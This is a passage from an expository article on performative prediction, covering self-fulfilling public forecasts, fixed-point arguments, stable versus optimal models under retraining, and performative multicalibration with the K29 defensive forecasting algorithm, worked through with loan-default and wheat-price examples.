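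An upward jump cannot by itself eliminate every correct forecast, because g has to drop to get from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. If g drops by J, some forecast near the jump is wrong by at most about J/2. In the Covid example, J is 1 and the smallest possible error is 0.5. Wisconsin's high-risk label has an estimated effect of 5 points, so it would force an error of at most about 2.5 points.

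*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports, citing the sociologist Richard Henshel, that some authors consider continuous reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 argument hardly ever applies. This view seems too strong. Jumps in the reaction are plausible where an institution acts on a fixed cut-off, but much less plausible where millions of people decide for themselves.

### Aubert's objection

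In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables. Votes come in whole numbers, so a candidate's share can only change in steps, and Brouwer's theorem does not cover functions with steps. The dispute continued in 1998, when the economist Steven Durlauf defended Simon in a review of a book by the cosmologist John Barrow. Barrow replied in a letter that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

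Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). Aubert's objection to the theorem is correct, but a slightly weaker result still holds. If a million voters each change their minds at a different forecast, each step in g is one millionth, and by the J/2 rule some forecast is right to within about half a vote. The steps can cause a large error only if many people switch at the same forecast, as in the Covid example. The objection matters even less for forecasts of probabilities, because the probability that a person defaults on a loan can change smoothly with the forecast, even though the person either defaults or doesn't.

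Other critics questioned whether mathematics could settle the matter. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's proof depends mainly on a sociological claim. It is right that no theorem can establish that voters respond continuously. But Morgenstern had claimed that public forecasts necessarily fail, and a single consistent example refutes that claim. Critics also called the proof redundant because election forecasts have sometimes come true. Those successes don't refute Morgenstern, since a forecast may come true when nobody reacted to it.

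### Finding the correct forecast

To solve p = g(p), a forecaster has to know g. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. In the wheat market, suppose farmers expect a price halfway between the published forecast and last year's $6. The correct public forecast is then $8.40. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that farmers will fully believe the forecast will publish $8, and the price will be $8.50.

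Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement for some groups. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. People in the model revise their expectations after each mistake. If the group includes a significant share of hermits, it settles at a stable equilibrium. A forecaster who can predict that equilibrium privately can then also predict it publicly, without knowing how many people believe the forecast. If nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, so a correct public forecast depends on the forecaster's credibility.

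Uncertainty about g can also lead a forecaster to publish a biased forecast deliberately. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show this for a forecaster who wants to minimize expected squared error. In a simplified example, inflation will be 4% if the central bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2%. The bank lowers inflation by x points for each point by which the forecast exceeds the target. The forecaster thinks x is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

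| Published forecast | Inflation if x = 0 | Inflation if x = 1 | Average inflation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33% | 4% | 2.67% | 3.33% | 0.44 |
| 3.20% | 4% | 2.80% | 3.40% | 0.40 |

The 3.33% forecast is right on average, but the 3.20% forecast has a smaller expected error despite being too low on average. This is because the bank's reaction is more predictable when the forecast is closer to the target. If the forecaster knew x, the best forecast would have no bias.

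Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare their theory with inflation forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve, which were too high on average in some long periods and too low in others. When they fitted a line predicting actual inflation from the forecasts, its slope was around 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, as it should be for unbiased forecasts, but clearly negative by the mid-2000s. Economists have usually treated such patterns as signs that forecasters are irrational or mind errors in one direction more than in the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer feedback as another possible explanation.

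Even a forecaster who can measure g may have trouble finding a fixed point. For a single forecast, one method based on the proof is to repeatedly halve the range known to contain a fixed point. The bank in the loan example could publish 0.5 and observe that 45% of borrowers default. Since 0.45 is below 0.5, a correct forecast lies between 0 and 0.5. Publishing 0.25 would give a default rate of 32.5%, so a correct forecast lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten such trials narrow the range to a width of about 0.001, but each trial might take a year and need thousands of borrowers.

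This method fails when many forecasts affect one another, because trying every combination of ten values for each of 20 forecasts would take 10²⁰ trials. A more serious obstacle is that, in more than one dimension, a computable function can have Brouwer fixed points that no algorithm can compute. *Variations on the Theme of Conning in Mathematical Economics* (Velupillai, 2007), a polemic against economists' reliance on fixed-point theorems, cites this result from logic.

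An approximate answer would be enough for most purposes, but it can also be hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies the search for a model that stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. In the simplest case, with squared error, such a model is a fixed point of the response. The difficulty depends on a number ρ, which in this case is the L of Banach's theorem. When ρ is below 1, repeated retraining converges. But finding a model that is stable to within a small error tolerance ε is PPAD-complete once ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to ε. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

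The result holds even when outcomes respond linearly to the forecasts and the only constraint is that each forecast stays between 0 and 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any retraining method needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case, though a particular bank's problem may be far easier. Perdomo's randomised forecasts avoid this difficulty because a forecaster can learn them efficiently from observed outcomes without knowing g.

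### Rational expectations and the Lucas critique

In 1961 the economist John Muth built on the 1954 proofs and gave the fixed-point idea a different form, called rational expectations, which is the assumption that the people in an economic model expect what the model itself predicts. In the wheat market, farmers with rational expectations expect $8 even if nobody publishes that forecast, because $8 is the only price that comes true when farmers expect it. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* notes the irony that Simon and Modigliani both disliked the theory that grew out of their work.

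The theory has the same problem of multiple fixed points. According to *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018), economists found in the 1970s that expectations were no longer unique once their models included forecasts of the future. For example, an asset that never pays anything can have a price of zero if everyone expects it to stay at zero. It can also have a price of $1 if everyone expects the price to grow at the rate of interest, since buyers then earn as much as they would at a bank.

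In 1976, Robert Lucas criticized the use of past data to choose policies. Equations that describe how people behaved under an old policy may fail under a new one, because people change their expectations when the policy changes. The standard example is the historical pattern of low unemployment when inflation was high. If this pattern arose because inflation surprised firms and workers, a government that deliberately raises inflation will soon lose the benefit as they come to expect it. The bank that forecasts a default rate of 20% from its old records makes a similar mistake. Perdomo treats the problem of performative forecasts as central to Lucas's critique. Economists responded to the critique by modelling how expectations depend on policy, often by assuming rational expectations.

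Morgenstern had attacked an earlier form of this assumption in 1935, when economists treated perfect foresight as a precondition of equilibrium. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) describes how he used Holmes and Moriarty to argue that perfect foresight contradicts itself. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) draws on his article to criticize modern macroeconomics, because rational expectations reduce to perfect foresight when a model contains no uncertainty. The theorems of 1954 show that foresight need not be contradictory when the response is continuous, but they don't explain how millions of people would each work out the fixed point of an entire economy.

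A fixed point does not always exist in these models either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu cite a similar argument by Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford about central banks that rely on private forecasts of inflation. If a bank used the forecasts to keep inflation exactly on target, the correct forecast would always equal the target, so it would give the bank no information about how to keep inflation there.

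## Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

The economists of 1954 looked for a public forecast that comes true. Machine learning usually aims instead to find the model with the lowest average error, even if no model is exactly right. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this approach to models that change the data they predict. For these models, "lowest error" has two meanings, and only one leads to a forecast that comes true.

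### The 2020 framework

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its forecast for every combination of features. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data have one fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using model θ. The map covers both loan applicants who change their habits to get a better score and those who default because of a surcharge. D(θ) is the same whichever models the institution used before.

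Let Risk(φ, D(θ)) be the average loss (error) of model φ on the data that model θ produces. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ is performatively stable if no alternative does better on the data that θ produces:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) for every model φ.

It is performatively optimal if no alternative has a lower performative risk:

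Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every model φ.

The two conditions differ only in the last symbol. Stability compares all models on the same data, while optimality evaluates each model on the data it would produce.

In the loan example, the model is a single forecast p, and a share g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p of borrowers default. The next table gives the average squared error of three forecasts, each measured on the records it would produce.

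| Forecast the bank uses | Default rate | Error of 0 on these records | Error of 0.2 | Error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

A forecast is stable if no other forecast in its row has a lower risk. A bank that uses 0 would find that 0.2 fits its records better, and a bank that uses 0.2 would find that 0.3 does. A bank that uses 0.4 would find no better fit, so 0.4 is stable. The performative risks are on the diagonal (0.20, 0.22 and 0.24), and the forecast of 0 has the lowest.

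### Why a stable probability is a fixed point

If the loss is strictly proper, a forecast of a single probability is stable exactly when it is correct. A loss is strictly proper if the true probability has a lower expected loss than any other forecast when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Squared error is strictly proper because, for a forecast p and a true probability q, the expected error (p − q)² + q(1 − q) is smallest only at p = q.

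Suppose the bank uses p, so the true probability of default is g(p). An analyst can score any forecast r on the bank's records without changing them. Because the loss is strictly proper, only r = g(p) has the lowest expected loss on these records. The bank's forecast p is therefore the best exactly when p = g(p). The proof does not require g to be continuous, so it also shows that a response with no fixed point, such as the strict Covid threshold, has no stable forecast.

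The same argument works for each group of similar applicants if the model can give each group its own forecast. A simpler model may be stable but wrong for every group. Suppose two equally large groups default at rates of 0.3 and 0.5 whatever the bank forecasts, and the model can't tell them apart. Its stable forecast is 0.4, which is calibrated for the two groups together but wrong for each.

### Repeated retraining

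When a model's accuracy drops, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study an idealised version of this, in which the institution deploys a model, finds the model that best fits the resulting data, deploys that one, and so on. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

With squared error and a single probability, each round replaces p with g(p), which takes the bank from 0 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and on towards 0.4, as before. But retraining can also fail to converge. If g(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0 makes the event certain, so the next forecast is 1. That makes the event impossible, so the next forecast is 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 for ever and are always as wrong as possible, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

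This failure comes partly from discarding old data. Suppose the forecaster instead publishes the average rate over all past rounds, with the same number of cases in each. The first two forecasts are still 0 and 1, but all later ones are 0.5.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a general condition for convergence that depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity s limits how much the data change with the model. If two models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most sd, measured by how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.
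- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change.
- The curvature γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ρ = sβ/γ is below 1. If two models differ by d, their data differ by at most sd, so the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most βsd. When a loss has curvature γ, a slope difference of this size can move its lowest point by at most βsd/γ = ρd. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by ρ or less. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is the steepest slope of g, and the condition is the same as the one from Banach's theorem in the last section.

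Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, it can fail when the loss has no curvature, even if the feedback is tiny. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome is y = 0.001θ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best model on those data is θ = −1. This makes y negative, so the next model is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever.

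### The forecast with the lowest error

The performative risk of a single probability under squared error is

PR(p) = g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = g(p)(1 − 2p) + p².

The bank's expected squared error is (0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.1p, because the p² terms cancel. This error is lowest at p = 0. A bank that forecasts no chance of default for every borrower has an error of 0.20, even though a fifth of them default. A bank that correctly forecasts a default probability of 0.4 has an error of 0.24.

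An auditor who ranks the two banks by squared error will prefer the one whose forecasts are false. Miscalibration adds 0.04 to the error of the forecast of 0, but that forecast also lowers the default rate from 0.4 to 0.2, which reduces the unavoidable part of the error, q(1 − q), from 0.24 to 0.16. Low error therefore doesn't prove that forecasts are honest when they affect outcomes. The auditor would have to compare the forecasts with the default rates, which would immediately show that the first bank forecasts 0 when the rate is 0.2.

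A forecast can also have low error without doing good. The false forecast happens to help borrowers here, but squared error is lower when outcomes are more predictable, whether they are good or bad. If the feedback were slightly stronger, with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, a forecast of 0 would lead to 20% of borrowers defaulting and a forecast of 1 would lead to 80%. Both forecasts would have a squared error of 0.20. The only calibrated forecast, 0.5, would have an error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast.

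Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example, a coin whose bias depends on a feature, in which the optimal model exaggerates. With one choice of numbers, a case of the first type that receives forecast p has a true probability of 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.5), and cases of the second type are the mirror image. The stable forecast for the first type is 0.643, which matches the resulting true probability. The optimal forecast is 0.75, although the event then happens only 67.5% of the time. The higher forecast moves the true probability further from one half, where outcomes are hardest to predict, and the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225.

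Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways to lower performative risk, which they call learning and steering. If an institution replaces model φ with θ, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well θ fits the current data, and the bracket measures the effect of moving to new data. Suppose the bank switches its forecast from 0.4 to 0. On its current records, a forecast of 0 has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.4. The switch then changes the records, which lowers the error by 0.20, to 0.20. A bank that tests new models only on its existing records will never find this improvement.

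### How far apart the two solutions can be

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within a distance 2Ls/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is s, the steepest slope of g. In the loan example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4.

The bound is most useful when feedback is weak. If g(p) = 0.2 + 0.05p, the calibrated forecast is 0.211 and the optimal one is 0.194, so it hardly matters which the bank chooses. Once the slope reaches 1, the bound no longer limits the gap between the two forecasts, because probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

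The stable and optimal forecasts can also coincide when feedback is strong. With g(p) = 1 − p, the performative risk is 1 − 3p + 3p², which is lowest at the fixed point of 0.5. They also coincide whenever a correct forecast leaves no error. In the simple wheat market, a forecast of $8 leads to a price of exactly $8, and no forecast can have a smaller error. The loan forecasts are different because even a correct probability leaves each borrower's outcome uncertain, and how uncertain it is depends on the forecast.

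### Strong feedback, jumps and fewer deployments

The original condition for convergence excludes many realistic cases. For example, it requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes instead that people respond to a model's predictions, not its parameters. This is more realistic, since borrowers see an interest rate and not the model's weights. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the loss then needs to be convex only in the predictions, which is much easier to satisfy.

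*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies feedback that is too strong for ordinary retraining to settle. In the simplest version of the model, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. The average watch time is a + bh, where a reflects the video's quality, h is the prediction, and b is the strength of the feedback. If a = 2 minutes and b = 1.5, retraining from a prediction of 0 gives predictions of 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes, and they keep growing. Hardt adds a penalty of δh² to the squared error, which changes each update to (a + bh)/(1 + δ). With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 4 minutes.

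This solution is not calibrated, because it predicts 4 minutes and people watch the video for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes. It still ranks two videos correctly if the feedback is equally strong for both. The prediction for a better video with a = 3 and the same b settles at 6 minutes, which is also half the true figure but correctly higher than 4. If b is only 1 for the better video, its prediction settles at 3 minutes, below the worse video's 4. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that increasing such a penalty to force convergence can eliminate the equilibria that matter.

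Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining when the response is linear. The bank's first three forecasts are 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The second change is half the first, so the slope of g is 0.5. Since g(0) = 0.2, the fixed point is 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the bank can forecast 0.4 next. Chance variation in default rates would make this estimate less accurate, and the method fails if the economy changes between rounds.

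Jumps are a more serious problem because a stable model may not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this by letting the institution choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single alternative has a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They show how to find one with any no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The institution runs the algorithm and then picks at random from the models used along the way. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the data those models produced, which is almost the definition of a stable mixture. The rest of the proof deals with sampling error, and the whole proof needs no assumption about how people respond.

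In the Covid example, retraining on all past data is such an algorithm. Starting from 0, it gives the forecasts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.57. The odd-numbered forecasts are 0.5 from the third onward, and the even-numbered ones fall towards 0.5. The optimal forecast is 0.5, so the mixture of these forecasts is nearly optimal as well as stable. But as with the coin toss between 0.5 and 0.501, none of the forecasts in the mixture is calibrated on its own, so stability of a mixture is a weaker guarantee than calibration of each forecast.

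Another obstacle is how seldom new models can be deployed. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. An older remedy, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lazy deployment, is to collect more data from each model before releasing the next. This reduces the number of releases but requires more data overall. Farina and Perdomo's method finds a stable mixture of models in roughly d·log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the tolerated error. Earlier methods for mixtures needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/τ. They prove that no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case when high accuracy is required. If ρ is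 at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model.

Farina and Perdomo call the older assumption that forecasts influence outcomes weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools act on thresholds. They cite Wisconsin's schools as evidence of a jump in the response to forecasts, but the estimate there is too imprecise to establish one. Their methods are still valuable because an institution rarely knows in advance whether the response has jumps.

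### Searching for the optimum

An institution can check stability by fitting a new model to the data it already has and seeing whether the new model does better than the deployed one. Checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would produce. In the table of squared errors, the institution would need the whole diagonal, but each deployment reveals only one row.

One approach is to change the model slightly, see whether its performative risk falls, and continue in the direction that helps. This works reliably if the risk is convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives conditions that ensure convexity and shows that a convex loss is not enough by itself. For a linear response with slope b, the coefficient of p² in the performative risk is 1 − 2b, so the risk curves upwards only if b is below 0.5. With g(p)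 = 0.2 + 0.6p, it curves downwards, and a bank using this method will move to 0 if it starts just below 0.5 and to 1 if it starts just above. Ordinary retraining would take the bank to 0.5 from either starting point.

When the risk isn't convex, the institution has to explore more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that uses each deployment to rule out other models. Suppose the bank has tried a forecast of 0.2, seen 30% of borrowers default, and knows that the slope of g is at most 0.5. A forecast of 1 could then produce a default rate of at most 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so its error would be at least 0.3. The forecast of 0.2 has an error of only 0.22, so the bank doesn't need to try 1.

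Another method is to deploy a range of models, estimate the distribution map from the results, and calculate the optimum from the estimate. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the calculated optimum can be wrong because the data are limited or because the assumed form of the map is wrong. Finding even a local optimum, a model that no small change improves, can be hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this for a setting in which people change their features to get a better classification.

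Real data on these methods are scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a distribution map by deploying different models, which would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments add an invented response to real records. For example, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues took a credit dataset and assumed that applicants would change some of their features in proportion to the model's weights. Such experiments can test an algorithm, but they give no evidence about how strongly real applicants respond.

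### Whether stability is the right goal

Kehrenberg and colleagues treat stability mainly as a substitute for optimality that is easier to reach and to check. They add that it can be a poor substitute even for simple distribution maps, and that retraining is then provably suboptimal. Perdomo objects that stability ignores that different predictors produce different data. He also proves that a sufficiently strong form of calibration implies stability, so his objection applies to calibrated forecasts too.

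This criticism is right if the aim is to minimise error. But people who read a forecast usually want to take the number at face value, and for a single probability they can do that only if the forecast is stable. The optimal forecast in the loan example has a lower error because it misleads readers about the risk.

Fybish and Susnjak's *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and describes a tension between predicting accurately and influencing the world for the better. It cites the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who contrasts an "appraisal" view, on which the influence of forecasts can be good, with a "mitigation" view, on which forecasters try to model that influence and correct for it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape a model until nobody trusts it and the second may give up real benefits.

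The framework can represent goals other than accuracy if the loss is changed. Suppose the bank's loss is 1 for each default and 0 otherwise, regardless of its forecast. The performative risk is then g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the optimal forecast is again 0. But every forecast is stable, because once the defaults have happened, changing the forecast would not change the loss on those records. An institution that cares only about outcomes therefore cannot use stability to choose between forecasts.

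## Calibration on the outcomes a forecast produces

The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists but give no practical way to find it, and retraining finds one reliably only when feedback is weak. Perdomo (2025) studies how well a forecaster can do without knowing anything about g, when there are many different people to forecast and the only way to learn is to issue forecasts and see what happens. Such a forecaster can pass a long list of calibration tests on the outcomes that the forecasts produce, even if the response jumps, but may have to randomise, and the tests can't single out one exact published number.

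### Performative multicalibration

As the last section showed, a forecast can be right for all applicants together and still wrong for each group. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each of many groups. Perdomo extends it to outcomes that depend on the forecast. Let x stand for a person's features, p for the forecast that the person receives, and y for the outcome that follows. A test is a function c(x, p) that gives each case a weight. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated with tolerance ε if

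|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection C.

Here E is the average over the cases the predictor would meet in use, so each outcome already includes the effect of its forecast. The predictor may choose its forecasts partly at random. People then respond to the forecast they receive, regardless of how likely it was.

The guarantee gets stronger as the collection of tests grows. With only the constant test c = 1, the average forecast must match the overall event rate, which is how Perdomo interprets the guarantee of 1954. A test that is 1 for one group and 0 for everyone else requires the same match within that group. A test that is 1 only for members of the group who receive a forecast of exactly 0.3 requires calibration at 0.3 within the group. If the collection contains every bounded test, each published number must be a fixed point for the person who receives it.

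Suppose a bank has two groups of applicants of equal size, with response functions 0.1 + 0.5p for group A and 0.3 + 0.5p for group B. Their fixed points are 0.2 and 0.6. The next table gives E[c(x, p)(y − p)] for three predictors and three tests.

| Forecasts | Everyone | Group A only | Group A at a forecast of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| A: 0.1 or 0.3 at random; B: 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.0125 |
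| A: 0.2; B: 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A forecast of 0.4 for everyone is right on average, but only 30% of applicants in group A default. The second predictor is right on average in each group, but among applicants with a forecast of 0.1, 15% default. Only the third predictor would pass every possible test.

A forecaster can pass the constant test without making any sensible forecast. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that copying the previous outcome keeps the average forecast within 1/T of the average outcome after T cases, whatever the outcomes are. Suppose a bank with the original response function, 0.2 + 0.5p, gives each applicant a forecast of 1 if the previous applicant defaulted and 0 otherwise. In the long run, 40% of applicants receive a forecast of 1, and 40% of all applicants default. But the default rate is 20% among applicants with a forecast of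 0 and 70% among those with a forecast of 1. The bank therefore fails the test c = p, because the average of p(y − p) is 0.4 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.12.

### Records that hide the forecast's influence

Multicalibration has an equivalent definition, called outcome indistinguishability, based on what an auditor could detect. Suppose an auditor receives two sets of records with the same features and forecasts. One set contains the real outcomes. In the other, each outcome is drawn at random using the forecast probability, so a borrower with a forecast of 0.2 is recorded as defaulting with probability 0.2. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every check in a chosen collection gives the same average result on both sets.

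To see why the two definitions agree, let A(x, p, y) be the result of a check on one case. Since y is either 0 or 1,

A(x, p, y) = A(x, p, 0) + y[A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0)].

In the coin-flip records, y averages p. The average value of A on the two sets of records therefore differs by the average of [A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0)](y − p), which is the multicalibration formula with the bracketed difference as the test. For example, a check that flags defaulters with a forecast below 0.3 corresponds to a test that equals 1 for forecasts below 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

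The coin flips depend only on the number on paper, so a predictor that passes seems merely to describe its applicants well. Perdomo notes that an observer of such data might think the forecasts had no influence.

The illusion can be stronger when g has several fixed points. In the earlier example, a newspaper's forecasts of a bank run are correct at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to publish 0.1 or 0.9. Runs then follow 10% of the low forecasts and 90% of the high ones, so the newspaper passes every test, and its AUC is 0.90. The coin tosses make this a randomised experiment, which shows that publishing 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises the chance of a run by 0.8. An auditor who doesn't know about the coin will conclude instead that the newspaper has excellent information about banks.

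### Forecasting against an opponent

The method for finding such predictors comes from research that treats forecasting as a game. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. This is called online calibration because the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

Foster and Vohra's theorem requires the forecaster to randomise and the opponent to choose the outcome without seeing the number drawn, as Foster and Hart (2018) explain in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*. An opponent who sees the number can make every forecast wrong by at least 0.5, as the strict threshold does in the Covid example. Foster and Hart call forecasts that the opponent sees in advance "leaky". Performative forecasts are leaky by definition, since people read the number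 and then react, so the theorem does not cover them.

Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can guarantee a weaker form of calibration, called smooth calibration, without randomising, even against an opponent who sees every forecast first. Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts. Suppose it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Under ordinary calibration, these are two separate groups, each with a large error. When they are pooled, it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, which is very close to both forecasts.

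Depositors and borrowers react to the forecast, but they don't choose their reactions to ruin the forecaster's record, as the opponent in this theorem can. The guarantee holds against every opponent, so it also holds for any response function, even if the forecaster doesn't know which one. Foster and Hart add that if the response is continuous, most forecasts from a smoothly calibrated procedure must lie close to fixed points. Forecasts near p all lead to outcomes that average about g(p), so a large gap between g(p) and p doesn't cancel out when they are pooled.

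Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, had already found a simpler way to withstand such an opponent. They add a gambler, whom they call Skeptic, who tries to profit from the forecaster's errors. In each round, Skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. The forecaster then chooses p, the outcome y follows, and Skeptic wins S(p)(y − p). If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

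- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster chooses that p, and Skeptic wins nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster chooses 1. Since y − 1 is never positive, Skeptic cannot win.
- If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster chooses 0. Since y is never negative, Skeptic cannot win.

A continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be zero somewhere, so these cases cover everything. The argument makes no assumption about how y arises, so it still works if y depends on p.

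### The K29 algorithm

Vovk and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm called K29, which Perdomo applies to performative forecasts. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two cases are. Skeptic's stake is the sum of the past errors, each weighted by the similarity between the past case and the new one:

S(p) = sum over past rounds i of k((x, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ)) × (yᵢ − pᵢ).

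A positive S(p) means that the event has happened more often than forecast in cases like this one. The algorithm then follows three rules:

1. If S(1) is at least 0, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is at most 0, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Find a p with S(p) = 0 by repeatedly halving the interval.

When cases have no features, one possible kernel is 1 + pp′, where p and p′ are the two forecasts being compared. The sum becomes S(p) = A + Bp, where A is the sum of all past errors (outcome minus forecast) and B is the sum of those errors after each is multiplied by its forecast. The algorithm only has to store A and B. If the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, it proceeds as follows.

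| Round | S(p) | Forecast | Outcome | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 − p | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 − p | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −p | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | −p | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 − p | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | −2p | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 8 | 1 − 2p | 0.5 | | | |

In round 1 there are no past errors, so S(1) = 0 and rule 1 gives a forecast of 1. In rounds 2 and 3, S is negative everywhere, so rule 2 gives 0. Rule 2 also applies in rounds 4, 5 and 7, where S(0) = 0 and S(1) is negative. In round 6, S(1) = 0, so the forecast is 1 again. In round 8, S(0) = 1 and S(1) = −1, so rule 3 applies for the first time, and solving 1 − 2p = 0 gives a forecast of 0.5.

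The early forecasts look reckless because K29 never estimates a probability directly. Perdomo and Recht describe the algorithm as correcting past mistakes instead of looking into the future. Its forecasts can look ordinary with more data and a more discriminating kernel. Vovk and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random bits, with a kernel that gives weight only to very similar forecasts. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a classical rule based on the frequency of ones so far. When they added 1,000 zeros, K29 lowered its forecasts fairly quickly.

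### Why K29 keeps the errors small

The kernel 1 + pp′ corresponds to two tests, c = 1 and c = p, whose running totals are A and B. The proof follows the quantity A² + B². A round with forecast p and error e = y − p adds e to A and pe to B, so the new value is

(A + e)² + (B + pe)² = A² + B² + 2e(A + Bp) + (1 + p²)e².

The term 2e(A + Bp) is twice Skeptic's winnings, (y − p)S(p), which the three rules keep at or below zero. The last term is at most 2. After T rounds, A² + B² is therefore at most 2T, and neither total can exceed √(2T) in size. The average error on each test is then at most √(2/T), which shrinks to zero as T grows. In the example, A² + B² is 5 after seven rounds, below the limit of 14.

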